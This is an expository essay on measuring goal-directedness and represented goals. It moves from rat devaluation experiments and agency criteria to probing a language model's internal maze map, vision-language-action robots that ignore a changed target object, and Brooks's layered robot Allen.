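If a rat presses a lever less after the food it earns has been spoiled, that is good evidence that the rat represents the outcome. But the rat might instead have come to dislike the whole box because it ate the food there, in which case it would do less of everything. To check, an experimenter can train a rat to perform two actions for two different foods in the same box, then spoil one food. If the rat cuts back only on the action that earned the spoiled food, something in the rat must connect that action with that food.

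In *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson set two criteria for explaining an animal's action by a belief and a desire, matching the two representations that Dickinson requires. Under the *desire criterion*, the action should change when the outcome's value changes, which devaluation tests check. Under the *belief criterion*, it should change when the causal link between action and outcome changes. Wayne Hershberger had tried a similar test in 1986 with chicks and a food bowl. The bowl retreated at twice a chick's speed when the chick ran towards it, and approached when the chick ran away. The chicks kept running towards the food even though this repeatedly drove it away, so they probably did not believe that running towards food would get them food. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) cites Heyes and Dickinson for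 the view that only strict laboratory conditions can settle such questions, and that approaching food is not in itself intentional.

### Changing what actions do

Kenton and colleagues generalized the belief criterion to cover machines. They count a system as an agent if a change in the effects of its actions would lead it to change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions.

In their worked example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can step left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability *p* = 0.75 and slips to the opposite side otherwise. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability *q* = 0.9, and in the left-hand square if not. A step to the right therefore gets the cheese with probability

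pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and a step to the left with probability 0.3. The experimenter can now change either number and give the mouse enough trials to notice.

| Change | Chance of cheese going left | Chance of cheese going right |
|---|---|---|
| None (*p* = 0.75, *q* = 0.9) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Cheese mostly on the left (*q* = 0.1) | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Ice mostly reverses the step (*p* = 0.25) | 0.7 | 0.3 |

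A mouse that is after the cheese should switch to the left in both altered worlds, while a mouse that merely prefers the right, where the cheese happened to be, won't switch in either.

The method can also separate ends from means. Suppose the mouse adjusts to the ice, which directly affects only the mouse's position. The mouse may be after the cheese, or it may just like the right-hand square. To find out, the experimenter can hand out cheese at random, wherever the mouse is. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it had cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese. This test is a better way to choose between rival descriptions of a goal, such as touching the ship's hull and reaching the source of the noise, than arguing over which sounds more natural.

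Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals, but only under strong assumptions, including that an agent responds optimally to every change, which real animals don't do. Hershberger's chicks may have wanted the food badly but been unable to learn a reversed rule. Adapting is therefore stronger evidence that a system has a goal than failing to adapt is evidence that it lacks one.

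By this criterion, a thermostat alone isn't an agent, because if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. The thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues treat most trained policies the same way. The numbers in the network stay fixed after training, so the policy carries on as before when its actions start to have different effects, but the training process would have produced a different policy if the actions had had those effects during training.

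The light-following robot with the memory cell also fails this test. If an engineer swaps the wires to its motor, it will turn away from the lamp at every step and never correct itself. But writing a new angle into the cell changes where the robot settles, so it can have a represented goal in the sense used here without having anything that corresponds to a belief about what its actions do.

A system may also pass the criterion without representing a goal, because Kenton and colleagues allow the mouse to learn about a change through repeated trials. An overtrained rat could probably pass this way, since even a habit fades or reverses after enough unrewarded presses. The devaluation test prevents this by withholding the outcome. To test for representation, the criterion would need a similar precaution, such as informing the system of the change without letting it practise.

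An observer can learn some of what a system represents by watching it adapt to many different changes. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) gives the example of a doctor treating patients whose disease states the observer can't see. By altering those states and recording how the doctor's choice of treatment shifts, the observer can work out how likely each state is and which states cause others. In simulations, this method recovered the causal structure with high accuracy even when the decision-maker was allowed to make fairly large mistakes. The method identifies a model that the doctor's choices depend on, but not where that model is in the doctor's head.

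### Measuring goal-directedness by prediction

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), where entropy is a measure of randomness. MEG gives a number rather than the yes or no given by Kenton and colleagues' criterion. It builds on Dennett's idea that attributing a goal is justified when it helps to predict behaviour.

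To compute it, one picks a utility function U and asks what an agent pursuing U would do. Agents can be more or less competent, so there is no single answer. For every average level of utility that is achievable, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything about the agent beyond its level of success. This gives a family of model policies, running from pure chance to perfect pursuit. The score of an actual policy π is

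MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ ( log π′(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

where π′ ranges over the family, *d* is the action taken in situation *s*, *n* is the number of available actions, and the sum runs over all the decisions. E_π is the average over what the system actually does. In words, one finds the model policy that predicts the system best and measures how much better it predicts than a uniform guess.

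Suppose a robot can move in four directions, and exactly one move is best in each position. A uniform guess gives each move a probability of 1/4, and the natural log of 1/4 is about −1.39. If the robot always makes the best move, the perfect-pursuit model gives each of its moves a probability of 1, and log 1 is 0. The score is 0 − (−1.39), or log 4, about 1.39 per step. If the robot moves at random, the best model in the family is the random one, which is the same as the uniform guess, so the score is 0.

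| Robot's behaviour | Best model's average log probability | Score per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always makes the best move | 0 | 1.39 (log 4) |
| Best move 70% of the time, each other move 10% | −0.94 | 0.45 |
| Random | −1.39 | 0 |
| Always goes up, while the goal is equally often in each direction | −1.39 | 0 |

The score in the 70% row is for a robot whose three worse moves are equally bad. The last row shows that the measure tests more than predictability. A robot that always goes up is perfectly predictable, but assuming that it pursues the goal doesn't help predict its moves. The same robot would score log 4 if the utility function could reward the act of going up. MacDermott and colleagues accept that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions if the allowed utility functions are rich enough. This is Shah's problem again, and they avoid it by letting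 the researcher choose variables that exclude the actions.

Oddly, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always runs to it, because in both cases you can predict the movement from where the cheese is. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could add a minus sign to the score in such cases.

They also tried the measure in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, with a cliff along the top edge and a wind that sometimes blows the agent upwards. The score depended a good deal on whether they specified the goal or had the program infer it. When they specified the goal and enlarged the target area from one square to four, the score of an optimal policy for reaching it went down, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of aiming for it. When they let the program search for the utility function that fitted best, the score stayed high, because the policy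 always went to the nearest target squares and so looked like a policy with a narrower goal.

MEG has a more basic limit as a test of representation because it uses only behaviour. Alexander's robot and Wei Dai's variant shoot at the same things, so they get the same score whatever is inside them. The score also applies only to the situations in which it was measured. On the battlefield, the goal of removing blue objects predicts the robot's shots well, but researchers could not tell from the score that this prediction would fail in the projector room. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like Kenton's might separate true goals from ones that merely happen to fit the behaviour. They also suggest that examining a system's internal workings could have advantages over behavioural measures, if researchers were better at it.

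### A map inside a language model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) combined both approaches. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model (a neural network trained to continue text) whose internal numbers OpenAI has published. The researchers gave it a text grid marking its position, the walls and a goal square, and told it to reach the goal one move at a time. The grids had sides of 7 to 15 squares and ranged from open floors to mazes. For every combination of size and wall density, the model made ten attempts at each of ten random grids.

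The model usually moved well, but did worse in bigger and denser grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so its success didn't depend on a bias towards particular directions. It was worse at ignoring irrelevant objects. When the researchers put a key in a grid with no door to open, the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. They suspect the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games.

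While a neural network runs, each of its layers produces a set of numbers called activations. Arghal and colleagues then trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to predict what was in each square of the grid from the model's activations just before it began to reason. The probe was right for about 70% of squares, and for 75.7% at best. A simpler probe that could only add up weighted activations was right for 39.1% in the same setting. The first probe found the true goal square 83% to 99% of the time, depending on grid size, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal. When limited to one square, its guess was less than two steps from the goal on average.

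The researchers used these maps to judge the model's moves by where it appeared to represent things in the grid. On average, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% were right on the decoded map, ranging from 37.4% in mazes to 88.4% in nearly open grids. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the failures come from an imprecise representation of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness.

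This improves on counting successes because it can distinguish an agent that misjudges where the goal is from one that isn't trying to get there. But the results support it less firmly than they seem to. In an open grid, two of the four moves are often optimal, so a wrong move could easily match an inaccurate map by luck. The real grid also accounted for the moves better than the decoded map in almost every condition, averaging about 87% across grid sizes. If the model steers by an inner map, an accurate reading of that map should account for its moves better than the real grid does. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to the blurring, and the decoded maps did do better than the real grid when they allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal. However, allowing up to ten candidates for each position also makes it easier for any move to count as optimal.

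The model's activations also contained traces of plans. Another probe predicted the model's next move correctly 66.5% of the time from activations taken after the model had reasoned and 41.5% from activations taken before, compared with 25% by chance. Using the earlier activations, it predicted exact sequences of five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% by chance.

Even if a probe can read a map from a model's activations, the model may not use that map. A represented goal has to steer action, so the decisive experiment is to change the internal goal position and watch where the model goes. In a preliminary attempt, Arghal and colleagues ran the model on a grid with the goal or the agent moved, copied activations from that run into a run on the original grid, and checked whether the model's moves changed. Copying one layer's activations at the text positions where the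 probe had read the map had no effect. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced the activations in all layers at once, and only at the positions that described the grid or at the one just before the answer. Replacing everything the model has computed about the grid's description is much like giving it a different grid to read. The researchers have therefore found information about the goal's location inside the model, and moves that roughly agree with it, but not yet an internal state that they can edit to redirect the model.

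### Can anyone measure a goal objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that research of this kind rests on a mistake, because nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measurement shows only how well a system fits the formal model the researcher chose.

Much of their case concerns how finely to specify a goal. A mouse heading for cheese may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. They doubt that any general method can distinguish a goal from the same goal with one more condition added. They also object that a goal may lie partly outside the agent. A mouse might search for cheese while aware only of looking for something yellow, and an astronaut might head for the Evening Star without knowing that it is Venus.

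Rajcic and Søgaard object to looking for goals inside a system because different systems can pursue the same goal by quite different means. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a measure based on the internals of a policy, but Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that such a probe can generalise. To support this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to identify which task a network had learned from its raw internal numbers. The classifier did no better than chance.

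That experiment proves less than claimed. You could presumably tell quickly which task one of the networks had learned by feeding it examples of both, so the information is in the network, and only one way of reading it failed. Arghal and colleagues read activations from a single running model and did much better than chance. The variety of possible mechanisms is a bigger problem for a universal goal detector than for someone studying one system at a time.

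*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), more hopefully proposes using interventions to distinguish the appearance of goals from mechanisms that store goal information and keep it stable. Rajcic and Søgaard's examples are a fair test of that general approach.

An experimenter can test whether the mouse is steering towards cheese or towards yellow things by putting yellow wax on one side and white cheese on the other. If the mouse goes to the wax, it was steering by yellowness, and "cheese" was the onlooker's description. Similar interventions can test finer distinctions when they affect behaviour. For example, swapping two pieces of cheese can show whether the mouse wants any cheese or one particular piece. No experiment could send the astronaut to the Evening Star but not to Venus,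 because they are the same planet. However, the choice of name doesn't affect how the spacecraft steers.

Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no series of tests will exclude every possible refinement of a goal, such as wanting cheese only until next Friday, but this is an ordinary limit on evidence. Chemists say that salt dissolves in water without having tested every sample. The experimenter chooses what to vary, but whether the mouse then goes to the wax doesn't depend on anyone's point of view.

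Their objection is strongest against single scores. MEG changes with the variables that the researcher selects, and MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this, describing it as the evidence that a set of variables provides. No experiment will settle how strongly a system must respond before it counts as wanting something. Some systems may not store a goal at all. Rajcic and Søgaard cite work by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues on mice whose brain cells track progress through a task, and take this to mean that the mice needn't represent the goal explicitly. That would limit what a search for stored goals can find, but it is hardly an argument against measurement, since El-Gaby and colleagues found these cells by measuring.

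Whether an internal state steers a system towards an outcome is a question of cause and effect, so represented goals are not entirely a matter of interpretation. In the light-following robot, researchers can test this by changing one number in the memory cell. The test is harder to run on a trained network because nobody knows in advance which activations to change. Researchers can more easily change the goal from outside, for instance by replacing the target named in a robot's instructions, and see whether the robot's movements change accordingly.

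## What instructed robots do when the goal is changed

The robots best suited to this test run on vision-language-action models, trained policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Several groups ran the test in 2025 and 2026.

### From an instruction to a movement

To build such a policy, engineers start with a vision-language model, a neural network already trained on images and text from the web, and train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks. Each recording pairs camera images, the robot's joint positions and an instruction with the movements that followed. Training adjusts the network until it gives those movements a high probability, so the network learns by imitation. The training score depends on how closely the network's movements match the recorded ones, not on whether the cup ends up in the sink.

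Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe a policy of that name from the company Physical Intelligence, which works in two steps. Given the instruction "put away the dishes", the network first writes a subtask, such as "pick up the plate". It then outputs an *action chunk*, a short run of movements for that subtask. With *o* for what the robot senses, ℓ for the instruction, ℓ̂ for the subtask and *a* for the chunk, the model is

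π(a, ℓ̂ | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, ℓ̂) · π(ℓ̂ | o, ℓ)

The instruction ℓ doesn't appear in the first factor on the right, so in this design it can affect the movements only through the subtask.

A smaller network called the action expert produces the chunk using flow matching. During training, engineers mix a recorded chunk with random noise, and the action expert learns to predict the direction from the noise to the recorded movement. When the robot is operating, the action expert starts from pure noise and follows its own predictions step by step, using ten steps in the simulated tests described below. This produces a series of commands, each made up of seven numbers, that shift and rotate the robot's hand and open or close the gripper. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, takes new pictures, and computes the next chunk.

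GR00T N1.7, from the chip maker NVIDIA, also generates chunks by flow matching. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, explain that its action module has 32 layers and takes in information about the words only at every fourth one. The action expert in π0.5, by contrast, can draw on words and images together at every layer. *GR00T N1* (2025), which introduced an earlier version, calls the vision-language part a reasoning module, but that label doesn't show whether the part holds a goal.

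A goal could be in several places. The instruction describes one, but a person supplies it. In π0.5, the subtask sentence is a good candidate, because it can describe an outcome and the next movements depend on it. The network's activations could also hold a goal that nobody has put into words. Or there may be no stored goal. Training could have fixed the network so that the sight of a certain kitchen leads directly to a certain movement, as a blue reading leads directly to a shot in Alexander's robot.

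### Success in unfamiliar homes

These robots can do useful work in places they have never been. Black and colleagues trained π0.5 on about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in real homes and a much larger amount of data from other robots and the web. Robots running it then cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in new homes, in tasks lasting 10 to 15 minutes.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later model from the same company. The model follows open-ended instructions in kitchens and bedrooms that weren't in its training data, and it can run an espresso machine. It also folded a T-shirt using a type of robot for which the training data contained no laundry folding, about as well as expert operators did on their first attempts at controlling that robot remotely. The company ran these evaluations itself. Ai and colleagues also say that earlier models often struggled to follow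 all the instructions they had been trained on without further training for the particular task.

A robot's success in a new kitchen is good evidence of skill, but weaker evidence that the instruction set its goal. The robot may have learned to put dirty plates in the sink whenever it sees them, whatever the request. It would then appear to follow instructions whenever someone asked it to do that. To find out whether the instruction matters, the experimenter has to keep the scene the same and change the request.

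### Asking for a different object

In *Encoded but Not in Control* (October 2026), Jiang, Cao and colleagues tested what robots do when the goal in their instructions is changed. Some of their tests used LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In its LIBERO-Object suite, each of ten scenes contains six groceries and a basket, and the training instruction for each scene always names the same grocery. The researchers kept the scene and the robot's starting position fixed and changed only the grocery named, from "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket" to "pick up the milk and place it in the basket". The milk was visible and within reach. They ran the same kind of test on real robots in six scenes.

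| Setting and policy | Went for the requested object | Completed the task with it | Went for the original object | Completed the task with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation, GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Real robot, π0.5 | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| Real robot, GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

Lack of skill can't explain the simulated results, since every grocery item also appeared in the training data. Two *world-action models*, which learn to predict how the scene will change as well as how to move, did no better, completing the task with the requested object in 0.0% and 1.3% of simulated trials.

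Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, had found the same tendency in February with a broader set of 50 new tasks in LIBERO scenes. π0.5 completed the requested task in 13.2% of trials and the old task in 60.9%. The robots resemble the rats that, after 500 rewarded presses, kept pressing for pellets they had come to dislike.

### Why readable information need not control action

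Jiang and colleagues tested whether the word "milk" was lost on its way through the network. They used linear probes, like the simpler of the two probes that Arghal and colleagues tried on their language model. For each combination of scene and request, Jiang's team averaged the activations at the positions of the instruction's words into one long list of numbers. The probe computed a weighted sum of these numbers for each possible object and picked the object with the highest sum. The team fitted the weights on some combinations and tested them on others. The probes identified the requested object almost perfectly for both policies, in simulation and on the real robots.

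That result rules out one explanation, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The probe was applied at the positions where the word "milk" was entered, so a network that only copied its input would also pass. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the policy may not use the information the probe finds, which was also a possibility with the language model's map.

A toy policy shows how information can be perfectly readable without affecting which object the robot fetches. Let *s* be +1 in a scene where the robot learned to fetch ketchup, and let *g* be +1 if the instruction names ketchup and −1 if it names milk. The arm goes to the ketchup if 3*s* + *g* is above zero, and to the milk if it is below. A request for ketchup gives 4 and a request for milk gives 2, so the arm goes to the ketchup either way. A probe could read *g* without error, and *g* does change the sum, but not by enough to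 change the choice. If the robot had fetched both objects equally often in that scene, *s* would presumably be near 0 and *g* would determine the choice.

Something like this seems to happen in the real networks. Jiang and colleagues decoded the movements that each policy was computing at intermediate layers, and found that naming another visible object did change them. But they did this for only one successful run per policy, and the movements didn't necessarily shift towards the milk.

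They also estimated how much the instruction's words contributed to the action expert through attention, which lets one part of the network draw on another. In π0.5 the words' share was 25.6% to 27.9% on LIBERO, 9.7% on the real robot, and about 1.7% on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots. Images or the robot's own state had larger shares. The words still mattered on RoboTwin, where their share was smallest, since replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut π0.5's success from 72.8% to 48.9%.

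Fine-tuning, the last stage of training, in which engineers adapt a general policy to particular tasks, offers a more promising clue. Before fine-tuning on LIBERO, π0.5's activations for the same requested object were similar whatever the scene. Afterwards, the activations in the middle layers were grouped mainly by scene. Jiang and colleagues don't claim that this regrouping causes the failures. Wulff and Cangelosi cite an experiment in which Bryce Grant and colleagues changed the activations directly. With the instruction left blank, inserting only the visual activations from a normal run restored nearly the same behaviour.

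### When a random sentence ruins everything

Another result in the same paper seems to point the other way. Jiang and colleagues replaced whole instructions with randomly assembled sentences, like "The rusty umbrella is resting next to the pizza", and counted how often the robot still completed the original task. On the LIBERO-Goal suite, π0.5's success rate fell from 98.0% to 11.7%, whereas a policy that ignored language would have succeeded about as often as before.

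The likely reason is that LIBERO-Goal uses one scene for all ten of its tasks, so the robot can't tell from the picture whether to put the bowl on the stove or in the drawer. Two other studies make it possible to check this explanation. Fang and colleagues ran π0.5 with no instruction. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trained a different model without instructions from the start, so its results show how well a model can infer the task from the scene alone.

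| LIBERO suite | π0.5, normal instruction | π0.5, random nouns | π0.5, random sentence | π0.5, no instruction | Other model, trained without instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.8% | 99.0% | 66.4% | 68.2% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.2% | 96.6% | 64.9% | 56.6% | 99.6% |
| Goal | 98.0% | 81.5% | 11.7% | 10.2% | 9.8% |
| Long | 92.4% | 94.2% | 78.6% | 71.6% | 86.0% |

If a robot can see the scene but doesn't know which of ten tasks to do, it should get about one in ten right. The last three figures in the Goal row are all close to 10%, which is strong support for the explanation. (GR00T N1.7 did worse than guessing with random sentences, at 4.0%.)

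The explanation doesn't cover the other rows. In the Spatial and Object suites, the scene alone is almost enough to identify the task, as the last column shows, yet π0.5 failed about a third of the time with a random sentence. It almost certainly had enough information, but a policy that has always received sensible instructions probably moves badly when it gets a strange one or none. Some of the apparent sensitivity to language is therefore disruption from unfamiliar input, and a fall in success doesn't by itself show that the policy understood the original sentence.

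Even on LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 may use only part of the instruction. When Jiang and colleagues replaced only the names of objects with random nouns, it still succeeded 81.5% of the time. They kept the verbs and prepositions, and their list of replaceable words included "bowl" but not "stove", so "put the bowl on the stove" could become "put the volcano on the stove". The remaining words may be enough to tell ten familiar sentences apart, in which case the robot uses the instruction more to identify a familiar task than to work out what it should bring about.

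### Reaching for things that aren't there

Examples in Zhou, Xu and colleagues' *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) count against the view that a robot that fetches the ketchup when somebody asks for milk is pursuing an out-of-date goal. A policy had learned to pick up a bottle of salad dressing. When the researchers replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they took the bottle away and put nothing there, the arm went to where the bottle usually stood and closed on air. This looks more like repeating a movement, as Alexander's robot did when it fired through the hologram, than like pursuing the salad dressing.

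Zhou and colleagues present these as examples and don't say how often they occurred. Fang and colleagues found that the sight of the old object also matters. When they removed it from one set of scenes, π0.5's success rate at the newly requested tasks rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Removing the object wouldn't have helped if the robot had been replaying a fixed movement regardless of what it saw.

Zhou and colleagues also replaced the salad-dressing instruction with strings such as "xxx", and the robot made nearly the same movements. They concluded that the instruction contributes little to what the policy does, which seems to contradict the collapse on LIBERO-Goal. But the salad-dressing task comes from LIBERO-Object, where the scene indicates the task and π0.5 still succeeded in 64.9% of trials with a random sentence, so a handful of examples from that suite would mostly look unaffected. *LIBERO-PRO*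 also reports severe sensitivity to slight rewording, which is inconsistent with its conclusion that the instruction contributes little.

Wulff and Cangelosi studied the networks' internal activations, using 10,000 recorded moments from LIBERO's long tasks without running a robot. Their exact method was activation patching, which Arghal and colleagues also used. It copies activations from a run with the correct instruction into a run with a changed one, and measures how far this shifts the predicted movement back towards the recorded one. Both policies reacted strongly when the instruction was blank or when "left" became "right", but only weakly when it named an object that wasn't in the scene. For most layers they used a faster approximation, which agreed well with the exact method for GR00T N1.7 (a correlation of 0.95) but hardly at all for π0.5 (0.09), so the detailed results for π0.5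 are uncertain.

Much of the disagreement comes from using "sensitive to language" for different measurements. Wulff and Cangelosi measured whether the predicted movements changed, and the random-sentence tests measured whether the old task still succeeded. Neither shows whether a new request leads to a new outcome. Jiang and colleagues and Fang and colleagues agree that it usually doesn't, at least for policies fine-tuned on scenes that were each paired with one task. π0.5 may well follow instructions better after the broader training its developers used to prepare it for new homes.

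### Giving control back to the instruction

Lian and colleagues explain why ordinary training produces this failure. Let *v* be what the robot sees. The information that the robot's actions carry about the instruction, beyond what the scene already reveals, obeys

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

where H(ℓ | v) is how uncertain the instruction remains once one has seen the scene. With ten equally likely tasks in a scene, the limit is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. With one task it is zero, so the training data give the network no reason to connect the words to the movements. This describes the data, and doesn't imply that a trained network will ignore every change of wording.

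In their tests on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, training with instructions made little difference. A model trained without them succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model trained with them. However, a vision-only model they trained on two large and varied collections of real recordings matched the recorded movements fairly well but had almost no success in simulated scenes that looked different.

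The most direct remedy is to show the robot several tasks in the same scene. In real-robot tests, Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task per scene, plus zero, one or two demonstrations of each alternative task. Over four alternative tasks with ten trials each, the model succeeded 3, 8 and 22 times out of 40, respectively. Two demonstrations per alternative task is little extra training for that improvement, though 22 out of 40 is far from reliable.

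Fang and colleagues also devised a correction that they apply while the robot is running. They compute one chunk with the instruction and one without it, and exaggerate the difference:

a = a_without + ω · (a_with − a_without)

In the toy policy, the score is 3 without an instruction and 2 with "milk". Setting ω to 1.5 gives 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, which still sends the arm to the ketchup. It would go to the milk only if ω were above 3. The researchers used 1.5 for π0.5 because setting ω too high makes the movements inaccurate. With a separately trained vision-only network supplying the second chunk, success at the 50 new tasks rose from 13.2% to 21.7%, and the share of trials in which the robot did the old task instead fell from 60.9% to 36.2%. In the real-robot tests with extra demonstrations, the correction raised the totals to 8, 20 and 30 out of 40.

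Fang and colleagues randomly left out instructions during training, a method common in image generation. This lowered π0.5's success rate on one set of new tasks from 24.4% to 3.7%, presumably because the network learned to act without instructions.

Lian and colleagues' method, LangForce, changes what training rewards. The network processes each example twice, once with the action part able to draw only on the images and once with access to the words as well. An added term in the training score is meant to reward

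log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

which is large when the action makes the instruction easier to guess than the scene alone does. If the robot would do the same thing whatever anyone typed, the term is zero. LangForce raised average success from 55.2% to 66.5% on the simulated benchmark SimplerEnv and from 47.8% to 52.6% on RoboCasa. On a real arm that had to pick up one of four vegetables, it succeeded in 97 of 120 trials, compared with 71 for the same model without the method. These are ordinary success rates, which can also rise because the robot grips better. The vegetable test is the more telling one, since the researchers recorded the demonstrations for all four vegetables in the same scene.

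### Whether a repaired robot represents its goal

If one of these methods worked perfectly, the robot would always fetch whatever the instruction named. The words can affect the motors only through the network, so some internal state would have to differ between "milk" and "ketchup" and steer the arm accordingly. That would satisfy one part of the definition of a represented goal. The other part is that the state stands for an outcome, which would not be true of a robot that had memorised one movement per sentence. That robot would fetch the milk from its usual place, but would still reach there after somebody had moved the milk.

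Robots have had mixed results when their instructions or surroundings are changed. According to Zhou and colleagues, π0.5's success on LIBERO fell to zero when they moved an object about 0.4 units from its usual position, and OpenVLA, an older policy, failed at half that distance. A policy that could put a bowl on the stove, and could turn the stove on, failed when told to do both in one instruction. But when Fang and colleagues asked a real robot running π0.5 for objects that hadn't appeared in its fine-tuning, it succeeded in 50% of trials with a cube and 60% with a basketball. Memorised pairs of sentences and movements can't easily explain this, because the robot had to match a word to an object it could see, probably using what the network had learned in earlier training. In four of its five failures with the cube, the robot fell back on familiar behaviour.

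π0.7 has a part that looks much more like a represented goal. Besides the subtask sentence, its action expert can receive *subgoal images*, pictures of how the scene should look a few moments later from each of the robot's cameras. A second network generates them while the robot works. A picture of the fridge door standing open clearly stands for an outcome, and Ai and colleagues report that such pictures improve the robot's ability to follow instructions. They also describe a person coaching the robot through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer by giving it one subtask after another, which suggests that the subtask sentence can redirect it as well.

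It is less clear whether the pictures steer the robot when they conflict with a familiar scene. The developers randomly left out each part of the prompt during training so that the model could cope without it, and leaving out instructions made π0.5 ignore them in Fang and colleagues' test. An experimenter could find out by putting the robot in a scene where it has always fetched the ketchup and replacing the usual picture with one of the milk in the basket. If the arm went to the milk, and followed the carton when somebody moved it, the picture would be a represented goal in the full sense.

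## Coherent action from separate modules with no common goal

A cart whose two controllers store different destinations may never reach either, which is one reason to think a robot needs a single overall goal. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes the dominant robot design of the early 1980s as a chain of three parts. The first turned raw sensor readings into a model of the world, the second used the model to plan how to reach the goal, and the third carried out the plan.

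Robots built this way were slow. Brooks recalls in *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991) that the best-known ones spent much of their computing time on perception and building the model, and worked in rooms where almost nothing changed. One of them, the Stanford Cart, lost track of its position because the shadows moved with the sun.

*A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) proposed dividing the control system by what the robot does, such as avoiding objects or exploring. Engineers first build a complete control system for the simplest behaviour, test it on the robot, and never change it. Then they add a second layer on top that can read signals from the first and replace some of them. Brooks called this a *subsumption architecture* because higher layers take over, or subsume, the role of lower ones.

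### The three layers of Allen

Each layer in Allen, the first robot Brooks's group built this way, consisted of several modules. A module was a small program with a few states, and it changed state when a message arrived or a timer ran out. Modules sent each other messages along fixed connections, which Brooks called wires. The modules shared no memory, and a new message overwrote an old one that the receiving module hadn't read.

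Allen's bottom layer avoided obstacles. The robot carried a ring of twelve sonars, which measure distance by timing echoes, and one module turned their readings into a rough map centred on the robot. Another module treated each object as if it repelled the robot with a force that fell with the square of the distance, and added up the forces. If the total was large enough, a module called Runaway commanded the motors to turn and drive the robot away. A module called Collide sent a halt signal whenever something was straight ahead. With only this layer running, Allen settled in an open space and stayed there until somebody came near. Two people could herd it through a doorway or between rows of disk drives.

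The middle layer made Allen wander. Its Wander module produced a random heading about every ten seconds. Its Avoid module added this heading to the total push from the bottom layer and sent the resulting direction to the motors.

Avoid's commands went to the same input as Runaway's. When a message from Avoid arrived, it replaced Runaway's messages for a fixed time, which Brooks called suppression. Runaway kept producing commands because it received no signal that they were blocked. If Avoid stopped sending messages, the block expired and Runaway's commands reached the motors again. Collide's halt signal used a separate wire, so it worked whichever module was steering.

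The top layer made Allen head for distant places. When the robot had been idle for a few seconds, a module called Whenlook stopped the wandering and began a search for a clear corridor. The group had planned to use cameras for this, but the vision program wasn't ready, so Allen used its sonars and usually picked the most distant point in the room. Another module, Pathplan, stored that point as an angle and a distance and sent Avoid headings, which suppressed those from Wander.

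### One trip across a room

Suppose Allen has picked a point six metres straight ahead, and a box stands slightly to the left of its path. Let the heading from Pathplan have a strength of 1, and let an obstacle *d* metres away push with a strength of 1/d². These numbers are only for illustration, but the rule is the one Allen used. Avoid computes

total = h + Σ (1/dᵢ²) · uᵢ

where *h* is an arrow of length 1 along the desired heading and each *uᵢ* is an arrow of length 1 pointing from obstacle *i* towards the robot. If the box is 30 degrees to the left of the heading, Allen moves in the following directions.

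| Distance to the box | Strength of the push | Direction Allen takes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0.25 | 9° to the right |
| 1.5 m | 0.44 | 20° to the right |
| 1 m | 1 | 75° to the right |

Allen swerves round the box. Pathplan receives no message about the box, but the robot's summed wheel movements show that it is now to the right of its route, so Pathplan sends a heading further to the left. If a person steps in front of Allen, Collide halts it, and the next command from Avoid steers it round the person. When the summed movements come close to the stored angle and distance, Pathplan stops sending headings, Wander's headings get through again, and Allen moves off in random directions.

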